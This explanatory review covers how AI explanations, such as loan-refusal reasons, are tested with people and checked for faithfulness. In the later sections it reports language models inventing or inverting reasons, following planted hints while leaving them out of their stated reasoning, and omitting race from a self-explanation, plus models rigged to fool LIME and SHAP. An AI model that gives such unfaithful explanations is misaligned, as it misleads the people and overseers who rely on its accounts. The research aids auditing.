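# Testing AI explanations with their intended users, and finding and correcting the ones that mislead

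## What AI explanations are for and how they mislead

An AI explanation is information given to a person about why an AI system produced an output, or why the person should believe it. For example, lenders give reasons for refusing loans, radiology software highlights part of a scan, and chatbots describe how they reached an answer. The research field that builds such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most of its methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure or a further request to the model produces the explanation after the output. Such an explanation can be wrong about the system, and even a correct one can confuse its reader, so developers have to test whether it helps.

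### One refused loan, explained four ways

A loan application from 1970s Germany, preserved in a public dataset, asked for 5,096 Deutschmarks (DM) over 48 months. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on records like this one, and it gave the applicant a 70% chance of being a bad credit risk. They had set the cut-off for refusal at 25%, so the application failed. Here is that refusal in four common forms of explanation:

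- A feature attribution lists the inputs that mattered and how much each pushed the output up or down. The length of the loan pushed the risk up most, a checking-account balance between 0 and 200 DM pushed it up as well, and the applicant's credit history pushed it down slightly.
- A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the outcome. With a loan of 18 months instead of 48, you would have been accepted.
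- A decision rule gives conditions that are enough for the outcome. If the loan runs longer than 36 months and the checking account holds less than 200 DM, refuse.
- A language model can write a whole paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, among other things: "At 48 months, your requested repayment period is dramatically longer than the average".

Only the attribution and the paragraph come from the study. The counterfactual and the rule are illustrations, with invented thresholds.

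The attribution comes from SHAP, the most widely used method of its kind. SHAP measures how much an input changes the prediction when it is added to each possible combination of the other inputs, then averages the results into one signed number per input, such as +0.135. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) brought counterfactuals into the debate. It proposes searching for the smallest change to the world that would produce the outcome the person wants. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year would have got the loan on £45,000.

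*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) explains a decision with a rule. The method generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, runs the system on each, and fits a small decision tree to the resulting decisions. The branch that contains the real applicant becomes the rule. In the paper's example, the system refuses anyone aged 25 or under who has no job and asks for more than 5,000. Neighbouring branches supply the counterfactuals, such as being older and asking for less.

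Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the language model the three strongest attributions, the applicant's details and the typical values among accepted applicants. They asked it for a paragraph of at most 250 words that left out the SHAP numbers.

### Who reads them, and for what

The purpose of an explanation depends on who reads it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, compares what different people need from explanations of a single loan model. A refused applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom the system helps to make a decision. Applicants want to know which few facts to change before they try again, or whether they have grounds to contest the refusal. The loan officer has to accept or overrule the model's recommendation, and may learn more from similar past customers than from a list of factors. IBM's public demonstration,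 described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), therefore shows the officer such customers and whether they repaid. Executives and regulators care about the model's behaviour across all applicants, and developers want to know where it is unsure or wrong.

Contesting, deciding and debugging are different tasks, and success means something different in each. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly say that explanations for auditors should reflect the system accurately, stay consistent across similar cases and cover as many cases as possible. They set aside the joint performance of person and machine as a measure for this group. For developers repairing a model, the seminar recommended comparing the repairs they achieve with and without explanations. The field's tools have mostly suited developers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026),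 which also uses a credit-scoring example, objects that technical explanations are aimed at developers and alien to consumers.

### Faithful, understood, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output. Comprehension is whether readers understand the explanation correctly. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish comprehension from how well people believe they understand, since the two can differ. Usefulness is whether readers do their own task better with the explanation than without it.

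The German loan example shows that an explanation can be faithful, understandable or useful without being the other two. A bare table of SHAP values may be faithful, but an applicant who cannot interpret +0.135 neither understands it nor benefits from it. A letter stating that the applicant's "critical" credit history counted against them is easy to understand but false, because in this model such a history helped. An applicant who spent a year tidying it up would waste that year. Another letter might give a garbled, untrue reason but end by telling the applicant to reapply for an 18-month loan. If that worked, the applicant would get the money without understanding why.

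An explanation can be faithful and clear and still fail to help someone with their task. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which makes it ineligible. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, explained the refusal by the assets alone, citing the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

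When several independent reasons each suffice for a refusal, an explanation gives the person a way to overturn it only if it cites, for every reason, at least one fact the person can change. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals selected for having more than one reason. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, fixing everything cited still left the person refused. Whether an explanation disclosed a true reason was no better than chance at predicting whether it offered a way to overturn the refusal. The largest commercial models did much better, offering one in 92 to 99% of cases. The main prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which probably encouraged brevity. Asking for every applicable rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

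The German paragraph has a similar gap. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored it as fully faithful because every value, direction and rank matched the attributions. But it also advised the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months, and none of their measures tested whether doing so would change the decision.

Some researchers reject faithfulness as the standard for explanations. At the seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Such an argument suits a reader who wants to check an answer, but it is much less suitable for someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what the lender's system did with the application.

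### How explanations mislead

An explanation is misleading if it leaves its audience with a false belief or a worse decision, whether or not anyone intended that. It may describe the system incorrectly, or describe it correctly but be misunderstood. It may be just as persuasive when the system's output is wrong as when it is right. Someone may also have chosen or designed it to hide something.

It is easiest to demonstrate that an explanation misleads when it is plainly false. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, had a small language model turn the attributions for one credit applicant into text. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000. The text left out the size of the loan, which was by far the strongest reason for the predicted default risk of 94%. It also presented age, income and the purpose of the loan as raising the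 risk, when the attributions scored all three as lowering it.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this error occurs, using 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, education and employment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated the direction of influence for 98.6% of the main factors, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did so for 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason against them. Faithfulness broadly rose with the price of the model, so a lender can avoid most of these errors by paying for a better one.

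Better models do not stop people from misreading explanations, because even a true explanation can be misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save for two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and her income has changed, and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt. Both assumptions may be safe if the bank uses a simple model, but either can fail if it uses a complex one, and she cannot tell from the advice which kind it uses.

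Her assumptions are out-of-scope inferences, which are conclusions a reader draws from an explanation that does not support them. People seem to make them without noticing. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision and found that the participants often invented an answer when the explanation did not contain one.

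Readers can make the same mistake when an explanation leaves a factor out. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of past default had almost no direct weight, because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. A notice based on the attributions would omit past defaults, and a reader would naturally conclude that they had not mattered.

Language models can also justify almost any decision they are given. One of Van den Bulck and colleagues' datasets concerned students whom a model had predicted would fail. In a third of those cases, all three of the strongest factors pointed towards passing. Two language models from the French company Mistral then described strengths as weaknesses, and wrote of students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Such an explanation sounds just as reasonable when the decision is wrong, so it cannot help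 a reader notice the mistake. The study had no human readers and did not measure persuasion, though an earlier British experiment had tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers.

Lenders can have a motive for concealment. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, such as a company developing skin-cancer software with the doctors who will use it, with adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank. The bank can foresee this, so it benefits most from an explanation that makes its decision look impossible to challenge.

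It also has many explanations to choose from. A single refusal can have many correct counterfactuals, and the standard attribution methods disagree with each other. When Pratama and Tseng ranked the factors in their credit model by SHAP and by LIME, another popular method, LIME's top factor came eleventh under SHAP. A bank could report whichever result avoids an awkward factor, or even build the system to deceive. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial records that differ from real applications, and a dishonest developer can exploit this difference to make them return harmless-looking reasons.

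Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods will not achieve the aims of a legal right to an explanation, because an outsider cannot detect when a lender has selected which explanation to give. Their argument is based on lenders' incentive and opportunity to do this, and does not show how often they do.

### Testing with people, and how rarely it happens

Much of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

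Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few factors an explanation contains. Van den Bulck and colleagues' comparison of paragraphs with attributions is an example. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate when experiments with people had validated the type of model, or would be premature or unethical.

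In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay volunteers, do a simplified task called a proxy task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what change would make the model decide differently. This is cheaper than recruiting experts and allows larger samples.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in the real application, for instance with doctors making diagnoses. In the strict sense, the users, the task and the data are all real. For the German loan, that would mean loan officers deciding live applications with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested comparing the results with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task, which is a demanding baseline. They left open which of the cheaper tests predict results in real use, so a developer who relies on one is assuming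 that it does.

Researchers rarely test AI explanations with people at all, though how rarely is disputed. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainability. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for terms that suggest human testing. After reading those papers and discarding 16 as off topic, they found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of human study.

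The figure is better treated as a minimum. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or 200 "participants", and a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search also left out reviews, workshop papers and work in other languages. However, its total includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with users may not be relevant.

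Suh and colleagues reply that even if their 0.7% figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. The error may be larger than that. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five tested its method with users. The true share across the whole field probably lies between 0.7% and 20%, which still leaves most methods untested on people.

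Not all of the 128 studies were informative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts as participants. Many recruited students to test tools meant for professionals such as pilots or doctors. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

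## What theory says a test must measure

Decision theory treats an explanation as a signal about whether the AI is right, and measures its value by how much better a person could decide with it than without it. This is a stricter standard than asking people whether they find an output explainable, which does not establish whether the explanation helps them decide.

### The explanation as a signal

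Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 60% of the time. A person can accept each answer or reject it and give the opposite one. If they see only the AI's answers, their best strategy is to accept them all, which makes them right 60% of the time.

The AI now adds explanations, which look sound to this person for 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, that is 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, leaving 6 right ones and 20 wrong ones whose explanations do not look sound. If the person accepts only the answers with sound-looking explanations, they correctly accept 54 and correctly reject 20, for 74% accuracy.

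Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and its explanations look sound for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer is then 60% likely to be right whether or not its explanation looks sound. A person who has only the explanations to go on can do no better than 60%, however confident the explanations make them feel.

Even an explanation that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones can be useless when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and, as before, its explanations look sound for 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 104 will look unsound, but 99 of those (about 95%) will be right, so the person should accept them anyway. With these rates, the explanation stops helping once the AI is right more than five times in six.

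This assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI work, gives the general rule from signal detection theory. In terms of the example, a person should reject an unsound-looking answer when

P(looks unsound | wrong) / P(looks unsound | right) > [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [stakes when right / stakes when wrong]

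The left side is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right answer, the right side is 1.5 for the 60% AI and 99 for the 99% AI. Rejecting the 99% AI's answers when they look unsound therefore makes sense only if missing an error is about 20 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, which may be true of a missed cancer.

A less accurate AI can be more useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives that people may decide better with a weaker AI if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Similarly, the 60% AI with informative explanations is more useful than a 70% AI with uninformative ones.

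*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the general form of a decision problem, which has a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities linking the states to the signals a person sees. The payoff need not be accuracy. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between.

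They then imagine an ideal agent who knows all the probabilities and picks the best action for each signal v. Its expected payoff is the benchmark:

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Without the signal, the agent has to choose one action for every case, which gives the baseline:

R(∅) = maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]

The value of the signal is Δ = R(V) − R(∅). In the example, it is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 for the informative explanations and zero in the other two cases. It cannot be negative, because an ideal agent ignores a useless signal.

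### How much there is to gain

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent who already has all the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because the explanation contains no further information about the world. Such explanations help only because people are not ideal agents. For example, a doctor cannot extract everything that a radiograph shows. The proof does not cover explanations that bring in outside facts, or readers who cannot see all the inputs.

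The framework separates three quantities:

- The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything observable about the case. It is the most that any explanation could unlock, and it depends on the task alone.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures the useful information that those decisions leave unused.
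- The behavioural value is the average payoff of people randomly assigned to see the explanation, minus that of people who do not see it.

A developer can estimate the first two before showing anyone an explanation, using cases with known outcomes and a pilot study of people deciding without explanations. Guo and colleagues tried this on an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what participants' own decisions already captured. Showing the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, which a developer could have predicted from the pilot. The method is less exact for text and images because almost every case is unique. Researchers have to group similar cases before they can estimate probabilities, and the result depends on the grouping.

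The same idea can guide the design of explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a variant of SHAP that credits each input with its share of the information that the prediction adds to the person's own decision.

### Measures from a two-by-two table

A test of real people can sort every decision by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. These are the counts for the 60% AI with informative explanations:

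| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 54 | 6 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 20 |

The 20 accepted wrong answers are over-reliance, and the 6 rejected right ones are under-reliance. Three measures follow:

- Acceptance of right answers is 54/60, or 90%.
- The error detection rate is 20/40, or 50%.
- The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 20/74, or 27%.

A test needs both of the first two measures. Someone who rejects everything detects every error, and someone who accepts everything accepts every right answer. Signal detection theory combines them into a single measure of discrimination:

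d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and it would be zero if explanations looked equally sound for right and wrong answers. A general readiness to accept advice is called bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate, so bias needs to be separated from d′.

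The third measure also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With the 99% AI, only 5 of the 896 answers the same person accepts would be wrong, or 0.6%. A hundred ordinary cases from that AI would contain about one error, far too few to measure how often people catch errors, so a test has to include extra ones. The tester can then recalculate the third measure for the real error rate, provided people behave the same way when errors are rare.

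The table has limits because, outside yes/no questions, rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. Using it raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. A test should therefore also record whether the final decision was correct.

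Accepting an AI's answer does not prove that the AI influenced the person. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that someone who had already reached the same answer may not have relied on the AI at all. In some experiments, participants therefore make a decision before seeing the AI's, and researchers count how often they change their minds when the two differ.

Outcomes also depend partly on chance. Two identical loan applicants may get the same prediction, and one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld object to calling it appropriate to accept the prediction in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would instead ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. Their argument is a good reason not to judge a loan officer on a single case. The table is still informative over many cases, but the fair benchmark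 is the best achievable error detection rate, which may be well below 100%.

### Why simpler measures mislead

Agreement with the AI is easy to count but is a poor measure of how accurate people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who accept two-thirds of its answers. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

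Trust ratings can rise along with mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who felt closer to the AI, on a scale that included trust, were more accurate (r = 0.26) but also over-relied more (r = 0.22). A developer could not tell from a high rating whether someone had been more accurate or had over-relied on the AI.

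Overall accuracy is a better measure, but it also rises when people blindly accept the answers of a good AI. Lai and Tan ran an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalyzed it and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. The AI was much better at this task than the participants, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would have raised their accuracy.

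Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, designed a measure to avoid this. They divide answers by whether the AI was right and by whether a reader would have judged the answer correctly without the justification, then average the reader's accuracy across the four groups with equal weight. Someone who accepts everything from a 90% accurate AI scores 90% on overall accuracy but only 50% on this measure. Across seven language models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers had more trouble judging those models' wrong answers. The readers were also language models, and their judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students.

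Researchers who correctly diagnose over-reliance can still choose the wrong remedy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the gap between participants' performance and the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting them in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate how well an ideal agent would do if it had to accept the AI's answers as often as the participants did.

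They applied this to an experiment in which explanations had not clearly improved people's answers to law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected over-reliance. Participants did accept the AI's answers too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from failing to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so telling participants to trust the AI less would have achieved almost nothing.

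### Explanations that make checking cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Their clearest example is a maze. The AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path takes a long search, but a person can follow the drawn one in seconds and catch the AI's mistakes. This check can prove that the maze has a way through but not that it has none, because another path may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

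A list of influential inputs rarely lets a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise, though the review ends by calling the film terrible. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer.

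Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier studies. The explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those cases the AI's answers and confidence scores had been enough to produce it without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also predict that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest path to one exit will not help, but drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

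*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier, but should change little when reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can help without proving anything about the answer. Even a general statement of the AI's accuracy, identical for every case, may prompt people to use their own knowledge. With the 60% AI, for example, an unsound-looking explanation does not prove that an answer is wrong, but 20 of the 26 answers with such explanations are wrong. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ on whether people can learn to use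 clues that don't fully verify an answer, which only experiments can determine.

Complementary performance is also hard to achieve in practice, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They propose treating it as one piece of evidence among several that a person and an AI reach reliable decisions together. An explanation that improves a doctor's decisions can be worth having even if the AI alone would do better, for instance where the law requires a human to decide. And the verifiability argument covers only people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, which is not what a refused loan applicant is doing.

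### When the explainer wants to win

Bordt and colleagues' argument about opposed interests matters more for that applicant. Explanations are informative only if they look sound more often when the decision is right than when it is wrong. A lender that wants all its refusals to stand has a reason to remove that difference.

The lender chooses the explanation method and also controls the model, the method's settings and often the reference data. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that could show which explanation is correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the lender's explanations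 and test its decisions directly, for example for discrimination.

Refused applicants cannot easily fill the gap by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations meant to describe the model's behaviour for cases close to the applicant's. Checking such an explanation requires several cases within the region it covers. If one applicant in a million falls in that region, 100,000 pooled letters will usually contain no other case from it. The paper proves that the number of cases needed grows as the regions shrink, and the regions are often tiny when the model has many inputs. The proof covers LIME but not SHAP.

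The argument from opposed interests is limited to post-hoc explanations of single decisions by complicated models that use tables of data. Bordt and colleagues expect models simple enough to read directly to be harder to misrepresent, though they knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings. They also observe that someone who must keep dealing with the same people has a reason to be truthful that they would lack in a one-off exchange.

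Commitment can restore some of the information in a recommendation. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) models a lender that knows its own scoring rule and recommends actions to applicants who don't know the rule. Applicants can rationally follow the advice if the lender has committed to a known policy for giving it, and if following it is in their interest given what they know.

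Cryptography can enforce part of such a commitment. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank commits to a secret model in advance, then provides a proof with each explanation that it was computed from that model by the agreed method. In tests on small models, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The system prevents a bank from swapping models or inventing reasons afterwards, but the bank can still choose, at the outset, a model and method whose explanations look harmless.

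Explanations known to be accurate may also be useful to an examiner. *XAudit* (2022) finds that such explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but leaves incorrect explanations to future work.

Developers therefore can't learn much about a product from testing honestly generated explanations if its operator can choose which explanations users see. The test should include explanations chosen to make wrong decisions look right, and someone with access to the model has to check the explanations the operator sends out.

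### How people read the signal

All these calculations depend on how often an explanation looks sound to its reader when the AI is wrong, and theory cannot supply that number. The rate depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A loan officer may notice that a reason is implausible when an applicant would accept it.

We also cannot tell from theory how readers will act on their impression of an explanation. The ideal agent knows how accurate the AI is and how often its wrong answers come with convincing explanations, but most people know neither. Someone who rejected every answer whose explanation looked unsound would be right only 89.6% of the time with the AI that is 99% accurate. Explanations that are of no use to an ideal agent would therefore lower this person's accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

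*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that several attempts to change how people respond had no effect or made reliance worse, while some that made people stop and deliberate helped.

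## Checks that need no human participants

Developers can reject many bad explanations before recruiting anyone. They change the input or the model, run the model again and compare the result with the explanation. An explanation that passes is accurate or stable, but people may still misread it, and only experiments with participants can show how people read it.

### Deletion, randomisation and stability

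A deletion test removes the inputs that supposedly mattered and checks whether the output changes. For a refused loan, it has four steps:

1. Record the model's score, such as a 70% risk of default.
2. Neutralise the inputs that the explanation lists. Every loan has a length, so the tester cannot delete it and might substitute a typical length instead.
3. Run the model again and see how far the risk falls.
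4. Do the same with randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is faithful, neutralising the inputs it lists should lower the risk by more.

The fall in step 3 measures comprehensiveness. The tester can also measure sufficiency by keeping the listed inputs and neutralising everything else. The risk should then stay near 70%.

Altered records can be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may then change because the record is unusual rather than because the input is missing. A true reason can also fail the test. In the earlier housing example, neutralising the family's excess assets would not change the refusal, because the family also owned a home.

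In a randomisation check, the tester produces an explanation, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and produces the explanation again. The explanation should change, because nothing the model learned is left. When Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018, some popular methods for highlighting parts of an image produced nearly the same picture from the randomised model. Passing the check proves little, because a method that returned random noise would also pass.

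A stability check compares the explanations of near-identical cases. If one applicant wants a loan over 48 months and another, alike in every other way, wants 47, they should normally get the same reasons. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this measure:

instability = max ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

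Here x and x′ are the inputs of two applicants, and w and w′ are their feature attributions. The maximum is over every x′ within a fixed distance of x.

A high value may come from the explanation method, or it may accurately reflect an erratic model. Running the method twice on the same applicant helps to tell which. LIME, for example, samples artificial records at random, so the reasons it gives can change from one run to the next. If the model itself is erratic, an explanation can be stable only by leaving out some of the model's behavior.

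### Different methods, different reasons

Standard explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This can happen even when no method makes an error. In an invented example, a model gives a typical applicant a 20% risk of default and a refused applicant 70%. The refused applicant differs in having a long loan, a low balance and an unusual loan purpose. The long loan alone would raise the risk from 20% to 50%, and either of the other two alone would raise it to 30%. The long loan with either of the others would raise it to 52%, and the low balance and unusual purpose together would raise it to 68%.

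| Reason | Risk without it | Risk with only it | SHAP value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long loan | 68% | 50% | +18 |
| Low balance | 52% | 30% | +16 |
| Unusual purpose | 52% | 30% | +16 |

Deletion ranks the long loan last, because the other two reasons produce almost the same risk without it. SHAP averages over all the combinations of reasons and ranks it first. A lender that reports two reasons could therefore put the long loan at the top of the letter or leave it out, and could defend either choice with a standard method.

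The tests can also give conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Either can also conflict with a third measure, which checks how well attributions predict the effect of changing the inputs. They argue that testers have to justify their choice based on the setting. For a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in its refusal notices, they find that the setting supports some of the choices and leaves others open. Supervisors expect lenders to validate their reasons, so a lender needs to settle the open choices too. It can at least commit to a method and a test before seeing which reasons they produce.

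A dishonest developer can even hide an input altogether. In 2020, Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP with models that discriminated on real records but applied a harmless rule to records that looked like the artificial ones these methods use. The explanations therefore listed the input used by the harmless rule. The same trick could defeat a deletion test, because the records that test alters may also look artificial.

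Examiners can often expose the switch by comparing the model's behaviour on real and artificial records. Some later attacks are harder to spot because they leave the model unchanged and instead skew the sample of applicants that SHAP uses for comparison.

### What language models leave out

A developer can compare a paragraph written from attributions with the attributions themselves, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, though this assumes that the attributions are right. Models sometimes invented a reason when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision. They did so in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out protected attributes such as age, and in 6 when it included them.

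A language model's account of its own answer is harder to check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, casts doubt on whether these accounts are faithful, partly because asking for an explanation may change the decision. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests rest on assumptions that do not hold for such accounts. A common approach is to add something to the input that could influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it.

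In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Written hints made the models switch to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

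Models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, probably because the hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, though the model may also have changed. Scoring the same traces another way raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and there were no human labels to show which was more accurate. The results are more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a product will omit something.

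Many users see only the final answer, which often omits influences that the reasoning trace mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

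Developers can also edit realistic cases instead of planting artificial hints. In one example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave their occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, though the occupation was the same. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Overall, though, the paper concludes that self-explanations help predict what a model will do. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a systematic search for details that shift loan, hiring and admissions decisions but that the model's reasoning seldom mentions.

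Testers who edit an input to check a model's stated reason also need to try an irrelevant edit, or they could mistake a reaction to any edit for proof that the reason was true. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between options described in short profiles and to name a fact missing from a rejected option's profile. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact. In the other cases that suited the test, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one group of three models, the models chose the option more often after this edit than after an irrelevant sentence was added, but a second group showed no clear effect. Even an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

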